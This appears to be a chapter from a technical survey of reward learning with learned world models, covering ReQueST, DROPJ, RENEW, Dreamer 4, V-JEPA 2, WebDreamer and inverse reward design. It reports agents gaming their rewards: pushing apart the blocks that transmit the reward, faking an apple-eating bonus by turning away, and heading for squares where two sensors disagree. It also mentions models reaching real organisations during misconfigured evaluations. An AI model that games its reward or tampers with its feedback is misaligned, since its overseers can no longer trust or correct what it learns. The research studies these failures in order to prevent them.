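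J is a score for how useful the person's labels would be, and p(τ) is the trajectory's probability under the generative model. The weight λ is zero or more and controls how realistic the trajectory has to be.

Suppose the robot already knows what a trip by road is worth, so J is 0 for the road and 1 for a successful crossing. The road always works, so its log-probability is 0. If the model estimates p as 0.2, a successful crossing has a log-probability of −1.61 and a total score of 1 − 1.61λ. The robot asks about the crossing if λ is below 0.62. Otherwise, it asks about the road and learns nothing. If the model assigns a successful crossing zero probability, its log-probability is minus infinity, and the robot will ask about it only if λ is exactly 0.

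### Four kinds of question

Ideally, J would be the value of information, meaning how much the answer would improve the agent's performance. This is too hard to compute in large problems, so ReQueST uses four simpler scores and synthesises one trajectory for each in every round.

| What the trajectory maximises | Purpose | Typical result in the driving test |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement within the ensemble | Get labels that are likely to change the reward model | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
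| Predicted reward | Find behaviour that the reward model wrongly rates as good | The car follows the road and takes a turn |
| Negative predicted reward | Collect examples of unsafe states, which are otherwise rare | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
| Distance from trajectories the person has already labelled | Cover a wide range of behaviour | The car stands still |

Asking the user about trajectories with high predicted reward reveals reward hacking before the agent is deployed. The search for these trajectories resembles the one the planner will run later, so it tends to find the same mistakes in the reward model. In the navigation test, the demonstrations moved up and to the right to reach the goal, and the reward model at first predicted high reward beyond the goal too, so the first high-reward queries were in the far corner. After the user labelled these as neutral, later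 queries clustered inside the goal.

It doesn't correct mistakes in the world model, though, so a robot that has learned the true R may still head for the bridge.

When Reddy and colleagues removed one type of query at a time, the effect varied by task. Removing the low-reward queries did the most damage in the driving test, and removing the uncertain ones hurt performance in the other two. Novel queries helped early on in digit classification but made learning less efficient later, because they kept showing similar digits.

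### Experiments with simulated users

In all three tests, a program stood in for the user and labelled the trajectories correctly. Reddy and colleagues ran each test with three random seeds and compared ReQueST with two methods that asked only about real behaviour in the training environment. One followed the current reward model, and the other acted at random.

| Test | Difference between training and final test | Best realism weight λ |
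|---|---|---|
| Classifying handwritten digits | Digits 5 to 9 in training, 0 to 4 in the final test | Intermediate |
| Navigating a 2D map | The agent starts in opposite corners | 0 |
| Car Racing, a video game | None | Trajectories must follow the world model exactly |

In the navigation task, the agent started near the goal and far from a trap during training, but near the trap in the final test. ReQueST's reward model classified every unsafe state as unsafe, and its agent never entered the trap. The comparison methods did not learn about any unsafe states, and their agents ended up in the trap 75 per cent of the time.

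However, this test provides little evidence about unknown dynamics, because Reddy and colleagues programmed the dynamics by hand. Each query was a single jump from the starting point to a new position. With λ = 0, that position could be anywhere on the map, including places the agent could not reach in one step. ReQueST could therefore generate queries about the trap directly, while the other methods required the agent to travel there first. Even a method that generated queries about random positions caught up eventually, though it needed more labels.

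Car Racing is closer to the full problem, because the agent had to learn its world model from images. Unrestricted searches there produced videos that nobody could interpret, so Reddy and colleagues had to start each query from a real recorded state and make every later state follow the model's predictions. ReQueST still outperformed the comparison methods, mainly because those methods seldom left the road and so learned little about unsafe driving.

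The advantage also depends on a change of environment between training and use. Real behaviour was a better source of questions when Reddy and colleagues tested the digit classifier and the navigation agent in their training environments, where ReQueST did no better than the comparison methods and sometimes did worse.

### Real people in a 3D environment

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced both the random data and the simulated user with people. Their agent sees a simulated arena from a first-person view and has to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge.

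Twenty contractors explored the arena for 160 hours in total. They were told to go everywhere and try everything, but to avoid falling. Rahtz and colleagues trained the world model on the resulting 15,000 trajectories. A contractor then watched 50-step clips generated by the model and drew a curve for each, showing how well the agent was doing at every moment. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to its lowest value near the edge. The first 500 clips came from random actions, and the next 200 came from searches for the highest and lowest predicted reward.

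Rahtz and colleagues report that these 700 sketches took 10 hours of work, though their figure of about 90 seconds per sketch implies 17.5 hours. Either total is small compared with the 160 hours of exploration, and performance stopped improving after roughly 250 sketches. The world model therefore needed far more human time than the reward did.

The agent ate two of the three apples on average, and training it involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training a model-free agent. The model-free agent ate all three apples but fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge, even in its best case. An agent that moved at random ate one apple and fell in about half of its episodes.

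Mistakes by the contractors caused all the falls during ReQueST's training, and Rahtz and colleagues say they did not try very hard to prevent these mistakes. But if each fall destroys a robot, reducing 900 falls by a factor of 20 still means losing 45 robots.

In a separate run, they removed every trajectory with a fall, retrained the world model and collected new sketches. The new agent was about as safe as the original. The contractors gave low scores for being near the edge, so the agent could avoid it without having to predict what happens beyond it. At the depot, a person could likewise mark the foot of the bridge as unsafe. That would protect the robot, but the robot would also avoid a repaired bridge that always holds, and so lose 3 per trip.

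The form of feedback mattered too. With good, unsafe and neutral labels instead of sketches, the agent ate barely one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had almost no examples of success.

Rahtz and colleagues chose the settings of their reward model by testing agents in the arena itself, and they point out that this wouldn't work for a real task. Accuracy on held-out sketches was a poor guide to an agent's performance. With a physical robot, any accidents during such tests would count as part of the harm of training.

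### A reward signal the agent can move

In another version of the arena, the distance between two red blocks transmits the reward. About one metre means a reward of 0, and each further metre adds 1. If the agent pushes one block, the environment corrects the distance at the next step, but if it pushes the other, every later reward in that episode is wrong.

The model-free agent learned to push the blocks as far apart as possible. Its reward then stayed high whether or not it ate apples, so it barely learned the task. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task. Its reward came from sketches people had made before deployment, which moving the blocks could not change. It still touched the blocks more often than the other ReQueST agents fell off the edge, because the blocks could get between it and the apples.

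The comparison favours ReQueST by design, since only the model-free agent had to read its reward from the blocks. That difference also makes the result useful, because it shows what can happen when an agent learns from a signal it can interfere with.

ReQueST agents also hacked a part of their reward that was programmed rather than learned from people. The sketches measured how close the agent was to an apple, so the best policy would have been to stand beside one forever. Rahtz and colleagues therefore added a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, as it does when an apple disappears. Some agents triggered the bonus falsely by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away, then looked back to do it again. Each false bonus was worth at least as much as 100 steps beside an apple. The search for high-reward clips had left out the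 bonus, so it could not show the contractor this problem.

### Comparing clips and giving reasons

People have to wait while ReQueST synthesises trajectories. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, measured the wait with real users in Car Racing. Each 50-step clip took more than three minutes to generate, so the 75 clips used for their best ReQueST model meant about four hours of waiting.

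In their own method, DROPJ, a person drives the car inside the world model for five minutes and visits dangerous places on purpose. The method cuts this imagined driving into short clips and shows them in pairs. The person says whether each clip is safe and, if both are, which is better. The reward model predicts the answer by applying the noisy choice rule that Jeon and colleagues use, with β = 1, to each clip's total predicted reward. Training moves the predicted probability that the person will choose the first clip towards a target. The target is 1 if only the first clip is safe, 0.75 if both are safe and the first is better, and 0.5 if both are unsafe or equally good.

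A target of 0.75 means the first clip's reward should be higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. No finite difference reaches a target of 1, so training keeps pushing the rewards of safe and unsafe clips further apart. Kazantzidis and colleagues present a theorem stating that this makes the reward model put safety first. But their proof shows only that safety answers have a stronger influence during training, which doesn't guarantee that the finished model will rank every safe clip above every unsafe one.

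Two unsafe clips also count as equally bad, even if the robot is only scratched in one and ends up in the river in the other. For tasks with several dangers, Kazantzidis and colleagues therefore let the person name the most serious one, and give each danger its own weight.

In Car Racing, comparisons led to better driving than labels of "good", "unsafe" or "neutral" for the same amount of the person's time. Adding the safety questions significantly reduced the time the car spent on the grass, though the car also took turns more slowly and earned less reward. Letting a person generate the clips raised the average return compared with ReQueST, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.06).

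With a second person's answers, the agent never touched the grass and scored about 2,090. A model-free agent given the true reward scored about 2,800 but spent about 50,000 steps on the grass during training. The results are encouraging, but they come from one simulated game, two labellers and ten test drives per agent.

### The first data have to come from somewhere

Kazantzidis and colleagues describe training as completely safe because the agent never acts in the real environment. But the world model had to learn from 600 episodes that people drove there, some deliberately unsafe, so the risk came earlier, during data collection.

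Reddy and colleagues reply that one world model can serve any number of tasks, so the damage done in learning it is shared among them. In the earlier calculation, estimating p to within 0.1 by crossing the bridge lost about 148 robots. If fifty tasks used the model, that would be about three robots per task. This is a good reply when the damage is expensive, but not when even one accident is unacceptable.

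People can also record work they would do anyway, which adds no risk. Whether such records are enough depends on the danger. Safe trajectories were enough for the arena because every approach to the edge looked dangerous, but they would include no crossings and so could not be used to estimate p.

Some researchers therefore want the data to include failures. *Ctrl-World* (2025) trains a world model for robot arms on 95,599 recorded trajectories, about 19,000 of which failed, and calls such data crucial. Kazantzidis and colleagues also suggest staging harmless failures, such as stopping a car against foam barriers. The parcel robot could send a cheap dummy of the same weight across the bridge, provided the bridge responds to both in the same way.

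### Dangers that imagined clips leave out

People can't judge a danger that never appears in a clip. A world model trained only on summer footage of the bridge is unlikely to show it covered in ice. Reddy and colleagues can lower λ to get stranger queries, and Kazantzidis and colleagues let a person steer into unusual situations, but both methods still depend on a model that has learned to generate such situations. In the digit test, ReQueST could generate queries showing digits 0 to 4 only because its generative model had been trained on all ten digits.

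A model's predictions may also contain made-up details. Rahtz and colleagues found that their model placed red blocks in arbitrary positions if none were visible in the first frame, so they started the agent where it could see the blocks. When two labellers went through the same 600 comparisons for DROPJ, both skipped 172 of them, partly because the world model had garbled the clips.

Other dangers come without warning. Rahtz and colleagues describe a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The cup is safe until the gripper opens, so there is no equivalent of standing near the edge. They suggest training the world model on plastic cups and hoping that it generalises. A robot that has learned to value carrying the cup may also have little reason to open its gripper, but this doesn't help when the danger lies on the way to the goal, as with the red blocks and the bridge.

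Finally, the person has to recognise the danger. This was easy for grass, where the two labellers disagreed on only about 2 per cent of the safety-relevant comparisons that both answered. When Kazantzidis and colleagues introduced errors into such answers, the agent tolerated error rates of up to 10 per cent to some extent but failed above 15 per cent. A person watching a clip of a drug treatment or a city's transport system could easily make more mistakes than that. Rahtz and colleagues also warn that future AI systems may tamper with their surroundings in ways people cannot recognise. Like Reddy and colleagues, they point to methods that help people evaluate complex behaviour, but neither group tested one.

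### Judging whether imagined behaviour is realistic

A person may also approve of behaviour that is impossible. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, give the example of two imagined routes through a maze. One takes seven steps, and the other takes three by passing through a wall. Someone who judges only how well the agent does the task may prefer the shorter route, and a reward model trained on that preference will then encourage the agent to exploit errors in the dynamics model.

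RENEW instead has people judge which clip is more physically realistic, and uses their answers to correct the world model. The choice rule is the same as DROPJ's, except that each clip's log-probability under the world model replaces its predicted reward. RENEW starts most clips in states where the world models in an ensemble disagree.

In mazes of 10 × 10 squares, 1,600 answers raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6 to 97.2 per cent. Choosing the starting states at random raised it to 93.2 per cent. At the seven seconds per comparison that Kazantzidis and colleagues measured, 1,600 answers would take a person about three hours. Learning a world model from nothing took around a million answers, or about 2,000 hours at the same rate, to match the accuracy of one learned from 1,000 recorded transitions. A program gave all the answers in these experiments by comparing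 the clips with the true dynamics.

Realism is harder to judge when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a bridge holds with probability p, and one clip shows the robot falling into the river while another shows it reaching the far bank. Under this rule, the model predicts that the person will choose the fall with probability 1 − p. If people choose it 80 per cent of the time, the model learns p = 0.2. But a person who knows that a fall is more likely may choose it every time, and the model would then learn p = 0. The method is therefore better suited to walls, which are always solid, than to a bridge that sometimes holds.

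An automatic judge could reduce human work. *WorldPhy* (2026) trains one to score the physical plausibility of generated robot videos, and checks it against people's choices between paired videos. For videos from unfamiliar world models, this check used only 50 pairs, so the measured accuracy could be off by about ten percentage points.

Even a plausible video may not match what the robot would do. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) studies a model that generates both a video of its plan and the actions to carry it out. During training, the share of videos that ended in apparent success rose from 18 to 50 per cent. When a world model predicted the results of the generated actions, the success rate stayed between 6 and 13 per cent. A person who approved a video of success would therefore often have approved actions that would probably fail. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026) checks for this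 error by comparing each imagined video with a recording of the same actions from the same starting state, but that requires carrying out the actions.

*Achieve What You Imagined* includes four tasks on a physical robot arm, such as closing a laptop, but the feedback comes from a world model instead of people. Kazantzidis et al. and Bhamidipaty et al. worked only in simulation, though Kazantzidis et al. call a laboratory robot a natural next step. Speed could be an obstacle on a physical robot, because the planner Rahtz et al. used took about 15 minutes on 50 machines to control an agent through a 15-second episode.

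## Learned world models in games, robots and web agents

In the previous section, people judged clips from models of a single arena or racing game. Larger world models now cover Minecraft, real robot arms and ordinary websites. Agents that train or plan in them need fewer real trials of their own, and some need none. But the recordings used to train these models took a lot of real interaction to collect, and people still specify the goal for nearly every system.

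An agent of this kind can misjudge an action in two ways. Its world model may predict the wrong outcome, or the agent may give an outcome the wrong score. If score(x) is the score the agent gives to outcome x, its total error is the sum of

outcome error = score(predicted) − score(real), and

score error = score(real) − true value.

Suppose a delivery is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. If the robot predicts a delivery but falls into the river, the outcome error is 1. If it correctly predicts that it will arrive with a crushed parcel, but counts this as a delivery, the score error is 1. More data about the bridge would correct the false prediction, but it wouldn't teach the robot that a crushed parcel is worthless.

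### Minecraft from recorded play

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, present Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to get one. The agent learned from 2,541 hours of recorded play by contractors, in three stages:

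1. A world model learns to predict the next video frame from earlier frames and the player's actions.
2. One small network learns to imitate the players, and another learns to predict rewards.
3. The agent practises inside the world model, starting from recorded situations, and adjusts its policy to earn more predicted reward. The world model stays fixed, and a penalty keeps the policy close to the players' behaviour.

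The recordings came with notes of game events, which Hafner and colleagues turned into rewards of 0 or 1 for 20 tasks. They also specified the order of tasks that leads to a diamond. The reward network therefore only had to recognise events that were already labelled.

In 1,000 one-hour test games, the agent made a stone pickaxe more than 90 per cent of the time and an iron pickaxe 29 per cent of the time. It found diamonds in seven games (0.7 per cent). A large vision-language model that imitated the same recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent of games.

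*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes an earlier agent in the same series that found diamonds within 100 million steps of live play. That is about 1,400 hours at the game's 20 steps per second, and the agent had simplified commands for crafting. Dreamer 4 therefore replaced an agent's trial and error with a larger amount of human play, which is worthwhile when people can act safely and the agent can't.

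Hafner and colleagues also tested the world model separately from the agent. A person tried 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall, and completed 14, compared with five in the best earlier model. But the model uses only the last 9.6 seconds of context, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. These are outcome errors, which could mislead the agent even if every reward label were correct.

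Hafner and colleagues also took care not to make the model too optimistic about outcomes. Half of the training sequences showed a player completing a task, so the researchers trained the model's predictions only on the other half, which they sampled evenly from all the recordings. Suppose a log of bridge crossings contains two deliveries in ten attempts, and a designer repeats the successes until they make up half the log. A model trained on that log would learn p = 0.5, and its estimate of a crossing's value would be 2 instead of 0.8, so the robot would leave the road.

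A model can learn much of the dynamics from video without a record of which buttons the player pressed. With actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model made 85 per cent of the improvement possible with all the action data on one measure of image accuracy, and 100 per cent on another. When it had actions only for the game's ordinary world, it made 76 and 80 per cent of the improvement on those measures in two stranger worlds for which it had only video. A delivery robot might similarly learn about bridges from footage of other vehicles, if some of the footage shows bridges collapsing.

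### Robot arms that plan towards a picture

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, first trained an encoder on over a million hours of internet video. The encoder turns an image into a long list of numbers. They then trained a predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, to compute how these numbers change when a robot arm moves. They used less than 62 hours of robot video for this, including failed attempts, with no labels for the task, the reward or success.

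A person gives the robot a goal by showing it a picture. The system then uses model-predictive control, with the cross-entropy method, to find actions whose predicted numbers are closest to those of the picture. Assran and colleagues used the system on arms in two laboratories without training it on any data from either.

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained a larger successor on 6,692 hours of activity, some of it simulated, from 12 kinds of robot. The table compares success rates on real robot arms and also includes π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which turns images and an instruction directly into actions.

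| System | How a person states the goal | Grasping | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC | One picture for grasping, three for pick and place | Cup 65%, box 25% | Cup 80%, box 65% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | One picture | 67% | 27% |
| π0.5 | A written instruction | 5% | 53% |

Zholus and colleagues tested the last two systems on the same robot, but they include π0.5 only for context because its training and goals differ. The figures for V-JEPA 2-AC come from other laboratories and objects. Even so, the pictures probably explain much of V-JEPA 2-AC's lead in pick and place, because the person who supplied them had done part of the planning. The three pictures showed the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place, and the system moved from one to the next on a fixed schedule.

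Closeness to the goal can be a misleading score when a planner is given only the final image. In one of Zholus and colleagues' simulated tasks, the arm has to push an object and return to where it started. The arm is already in the right place in the first image, so a planner that looks only one step ahead may favour keeping it still. No model succeeded until its training had used about 10²² arithmetic operations, even though any movement of the object towards its target counted as success.

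Better predictions didn't always lead to better plans. As Zholus and colleagues used more computation, the average error over nine predicted steps fell smoothly, but smaller models often beat larger ones in a task with an obstacle. The researchers had trained the models to predict only two steps ahead from their own outputs. When they trained them with ten-step predictions, performance rose steadily with computation.

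More computation alone may not remove the remaining errors. Zholus and colleagues fit the prediction error L to the training computation C with

L(C) = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C),

where E is the error that remains however large C becomes. For real robot video from unfamiliar scenes, E is about 0.22, and the formula already gives roughly 0.23 at 10²² operations. The ten-step training lowered this limit, so it depends on the method as well as on the data.

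Other changes to the method can also help. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) reports a success rate of 86.1 per cent on four families of robot-arm tasks with visual goals, compared with 35.2 per cent for V-JEPA 2.1. Replacing only the predictor in V-JEPA 2.1 raised its rate to 58.3 per cent, so better prediction accounts for part of the gain.

Predicting a compressed image is also faster than generating a realistic one. On one graphics card, V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose an action. Cosmos, a model that generates video, took four minutes even though it evaluated a tenth as many plans in each round of the search. It also never completed the pick-and-place task.

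These systems still needed some manual work on site. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions before they found one that worked. Zholus and colleagues made their goal pictures by moving the real robot through a set motion and placing the object by hand. This is easy with a cup on a table, but taking a real photograph of the delivery robot on the far bank requires getting it there first.

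The picture also doesn't show what a delivery is worth. A robot that knows p = 0.2 and has a picture of parcel B on the far bank can look for the safest way to produce that scene, but it can't tell whether to take parcel A by road instead, because that depends on whether pR is more than 1.

### Training robots inside a video model

A robot can practise in a world model beforehand instead of planning each action. *World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) starts with a vision-language-action model trained on human demonstrations. Given one image and a written instruction, this model makes eight attempts of up to 40 steps in a video model. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, scores the video of each attempt 1 for success or 0 for failure. The robot doesn't move during this training.

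Sharma and colleagues then tested the policy on a real arm, with 50 attempts at each of four tasks.

| Task | Demonstrations only | Practice in a software simulator | Practice in the video model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the eggplant in the blue sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the eggplant in the yellow basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

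The gains on the eggplant tasks are large, but the simulator used for comparison had a different reward as well as different dynamics. Sharma and colleagues gave partial credit in the simulator, instead of 1 or 0, because the starting policy so rarely completed most tasks there. Closing the drawer was the exception, and it was also the task where the simulator gave the better result.

Score errors can have a large effect on this kind of training. An attempt with score r changes the policy in proportion to its weight, (r − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the eight scores. Apparent successes get more weight when they are rarer. If three attempts get a 1, each has a weight of about 1.2, but if all eight fail and GPT-4o mistakenly passes one, that attempt has a weight of about 2.5. The opposite mistake does less damage, because if GPT-4o misses the only success in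 a group, all eight scores are 0 and the method discards the group.

Errors in predicted outcomes matter just as much. *PlayWorld* (2026) warns that in tasks with a lot of contact, small errors can quickly lead a world model to predict impossible events, and then to inconsistent rankings of policies. To address this, it collects more varied real contact data through autonomous play. *VLAW* (2026) attributes over-optimism to training data that consist mostly of successful demonstrations. It therefore runs the policy on a real robot, labels each attempt as a success or a failure, and retrains the world model on both. A separate reward model classifies videos by whether the robot completes its instruction, and the designer can make this classification stricter.

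*World-VLA-Loop* (2026) trains one model to predict both the video and the reward. The policy practises in this model, then runs in the real world to collect new successes and failures, and the cycle repeats.

Learned world models reduce the number of real trials a robot needs, but don't eliminate them. *WorldSample* (2026) reports a 95 per cent success rate on two real-robot tasks, insertion and sorting, with 50 and 33 per cent fewer real steps than the methods it was compared with. Its video model performed poorly on the target robot until it was trained on data from that robot.

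### Predicting the next web page

A software agent can cause irreversible harm even without a body. It can spend money on an order, permanently delete a file, or send a message that someone reads before it can be retracted. Trying every button is therefore a poor way to learn how a website works.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, use a large language model to predict what a click would do. Such a model has read so much about websites that it can often guess the next page. Their system, WebDreamer, repeats four steps:

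1. The language model proposes several actions and drops those that look irrelevant.
2. For each remaining action, it describes in words how the page would change.
3. It scores the result as 1 if the task would be complete, 0.5 if the agent would be on track and 0 otherwise. The system averages several predictions and scores for each action.
4. The agent carries out the action with the highest score and looks at the real page.

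In one example, the agent can open "Office Products", open "Electronics" or type "Disk" into a search box. It predicts the result of each and chooses "Electronics", with a score of 0.8.

Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer with an agent that acts without looking ahead and one that uses tree search, which tries actions on the site itself and backtracks when they don't help. All three agents used GPT-4o.

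| Measure | No look-ahead | Tree search | WebDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 233 tasks on self-hosted websites | 17.6% | 26.2% | 23.6% |
| Success on 100 tasks on live websites | 26.0% | Not feasible | 37.0% |
| Success on another 104 tasks on live websites | 20.2% | Not feasible | 25.0% |
| Actions per task, self-hosted websites | 3.4 to 5.1 | 9.9 to 13.6 | 4.1 to 5.2 |
| Seconds per task, self-hosted websites | 68 to 88 | 749 to 972 | 179 to 234 |

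Tree search returns to an earlier page by resetting the website and repeating the actions that led there. Nobody can do this with a real shop, so tree search and WebDreamer were never compared on live pages. On the self-hosted sites, tree search solved six more tasks than WebDreamer, too few to show that it is better, and took four to five times as long. A test environment that seems isolated may not be, since Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had reached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

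The predictions seem to help. When Gu and colleagues had the language model score the actions directly, without predicting their results, most of the gain disappeared. But predicting two or three steps ahead worked less well than predicting one. The language model tended to generate convenient next actions that weren't available on the predicted page, so every plan began to look plausible. An agent that looks only one click ahead can avoid an obvious "Place order" button, but it may miss a free trial that turns into a paid subscription several steps later.

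### How accurate the predictions are

Gu and colleagues also trained a smaller world model, Dreamer-7B, on 3.1 million web interactions. A program collected these by clicking, typing and choosing options on real web pages, at random but with some guidance. The team later removed potentially harmful data, but this couldn't undo any effects of the clicks themselves. As with ReQueST, an agent that avoids exploration once deployed may depend on a world model built partly through random exploration.

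With Dreamer-7B, the agent succeeded on 35 per cent of one set of live tasks and 24 per cent of the other, nearly as often as with GPT-4o. In a separate test of 44 tasks, Gu and colleagues checked whether the correct action scored at least as high as the wrong ones. Dreamer-7B passed in 83 per cent of situations, but it passed every time in only 52 per cent of tasks.

The second figure is about what we would expect from the first. The tasks had 3.2 tested situations on average, and 0.83 to the power of 3.2 is 0.55. At the same rate, an agent would get through ten such decisions without a mistake about 15 per cent of the time. The test counts a tie as correct, so the true rate of good choices may be lower. It also combines errors in prediction with errors in scoring, because the agent scores its own predictions. A tester could separate the two by carrying out harmless actions and having the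 language model score the resulting real pages too.

Later work suggests that a prediction doesn't have to look realistic to be useful. *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) finds that agents benefit more from knowing that a menu will open than from seeing its icons drawn accurately. Agents using the paper's model did better than agents using an image generator whose predictions looked more like the real screen. The model's predictions also helped agents avoid repeating actions that lead back to the same screen.

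*Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, notes that an agent calling an external tool, such as a database, may change something it can't observe directly, and recommends predicting the outcome before making the call. It also describes a test set for phone agents with 1.4 million examples of a state, an action and the state that followed.

Two systems use predictions mainly to prevent harm. *SafePred* (2026) has a language model predict the short-term and long-term effects of a computer action, check them against written safety policies and advise the agent if it finds a violation. *SeerGuard* (2026) screens the user's instruction to a phone agent and then predicts the consequences of individual actions, so it can intervene before an unsafe one. Both depend on the prediction including the harmful effect. For example, a rule against sending private data won't help if the prediction doesn't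 mention that a button sends a message.

A guard of this kind also has to avoid stopping too many safe actions. Suppose 1 action in 100 is harmful, and a guard stops 90 per cent of harmful actions and 5 per cent of safe ones. In 1,000 actions, it would stop nine harmful actions, miss one and interrupt about 50 safe ones. Users might then start approving everything, which would make the guard useless.

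### Which systems learn the reward

Most of these systems start with a stated goal, though a few learn to recognise success from labels. None of them infers what people want from how people behave, which is what inverse reinforcement learning does.

| System | Source of the goal or reward | What training teaches about the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer 4 | Labelled game events and a written order of tasks | How to recognise the labelled events |
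| V-JEPA 2-AC, RoboJEPA and *Slot-JEPA* | Pictures of the goal | Nothing |
| World-Gymnast | A written instruction, with GPT-4o as judge | Nothing, as the judge stays the same |
| *World-VLA-Loop* | Rewards that accompany the training videos | How to predict reward along with the video |
| WebDreamer | The user's instruction, with a language model as judge | Nothing |
| *SafePred* | The user's goal and written safety policies | Nothing |

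Dreamer 4 and *World-VLA-Loop* are the most directly relevant to reward learning, because they train a reward model that has to work on imagined outcomes. But in both, someone must already have decided which outcomes count. Dreamer 4's method could train the delivery robot to recognise a delivery of parcel B, but a person would still have to label that delivery as worth 4.

Instructions leave part of the reward unstated. Someone who asks a web agent to buy a disk probably doesn't want a magazine subscription as well. A language model may infer this, but WebDreamer's scoring step assesses only whether the predicted steps complete the task. Dreamer-7B also learned to briefly describe the most important changes, leaving out much of the irrelevant detail in GPT-4o's predictions. It could also leave out a ticked subscription box.

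A designer could add a learned reward to the robot models. Assran and colleagues trained theirs without any goal, so the same predictions could be scored by a reward model trained on people's judgements instead of by closeness to a goal picture. As with value-equivalent models, though, the details that the encoder leaves out could matter to people. Its training favours the predictable parts of a scene over details such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree, so it might also lose a hairline crack in a vase.

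## When feedback does not settle the true reward

A robot with better vision and more labels might learn that a hairline crack in a vase matters, but other doubts about the reward would remain even if it could collect feedback forever without harming anything. Feedback covers only the situations people had in mind when they gave it. A capable agent can also affect the people and devices that supply the feedback, and then the data partly reflect the agent's own behaviour.

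### A stated reward as evidence

Suppose an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function for this and tests it on maps that contain only dirt, grass and targets. In use, the robot meets lava, which she never considered. The reward her function gives lava is therefore arbitrary, and a robot that treats the function as the true reward may drive straight in.

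This example comes from Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*. They treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one, to be read in the light of the environment the designer wrote it for. Let w̃ be the weights she wrote for features such as the number of grass squares crossed, w the weights she intends, and M̃ the test environment. Then

P(w̃ | w, M̃) ∝ exp(β × the expected intended reward of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M̃).

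A designer is thus likely to write a function if it leads to behaviour she wants in the environment she tests. As in the choice rule that Jeon and colleagues use, β measures how reliable she is. Bayes' rule turns this around:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

Here φ̃ lists the average features of the behaviour that w̃ produces in testing, and Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every function she could have written. Dividing by Z(w) stops a candidate from being judged more likely just because it assigns high reward to all behaviour.

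No route on the test maps crosses lava, so two candidate rewards that differ only in their weight for lava fit the evidence equally well. More tests on the same kind of map would not separate them.

The same reasoning applies at the depot. Suppose the designer wrote a reward of 1 for either parcel and tested the robot on the present bridge, with p = 0.2. The robot took the road, which is also right if R = 4, so she had no reason to correct the function. Assume that β is 10, that all values of R are equally likely beforehand, and that half the functions she might have written would have sent the robot onto the bridge. Then R = 4 is 88 per cent as probable as R = 1, while R = 6 is 12 per cent as probable. From the written 1, the robot can therefore infer little more than that R is probably below about 5, which it would also learn from watching a person take the road.

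Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this similarity as a shortcut. Their robot computes how it would behave in testing under the written reward, treats that behavior as if the designer had demonstrated it β times, and runs inverse reinforcement learning. If the robot's model of the dynamics is wrong, the method therefore gets the reward wrong in the same way.

### Planning for the worst remaining reward

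A robot that represents its uncertainty about the reward for lava must still choose a route. Suppose reaching the target gives a reward of 10 and each step gives −1. The direct route takes four steps and crosses one lava square, while a detour around the lava takes eight. The robot assigns equal probability to lava rewards of −20, 0 and 20.

| | Lava worth −20 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth 20 | Average | Worst case |
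|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | −14 | 6 | 26 | 6 | −14 |
| Detour | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the robot maximises the average, it drives through the lava, just as it would if it were certain that lava is worth 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore draw a sample of weights from the robot's beliefs and choose the route with the best worst case:

maximise over routes ξ: min over sampled weights wᵢ of wᵢ·φ(ξ).

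Taking the worst weights separately at each step is more cautious than taking them once for the whole route, and it worked better. With the whole-route version, a limited sample may not contain a single reward function that gives every doubtful terrain a low reward.

In their tests, lava covered 5 per cent of the new maps, and they counted how often the robot touched it. The cautious robot touched lava much less often than one that took the written reward literally. It also coped with a form of reward hacking. Two sensors had always given matching readings in training, but on the new maps some squares registered as a target on one and as grass on the other. The literal robot could head for these squares, while the cautious one went to a target that registered on both sensors.

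A harder test removed the lava label and described each square with 50 noisy numbers. The method still helped when the designer's reward used those numbers directly. All methods did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier was likely to mistake at least one lava square for a target. No human designer took part in these tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues picked the written rewards at random or fixed them in advance, so the results don't show whether real designers make the kind of mistakes the formula assumes.

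### When caution blocks useful action

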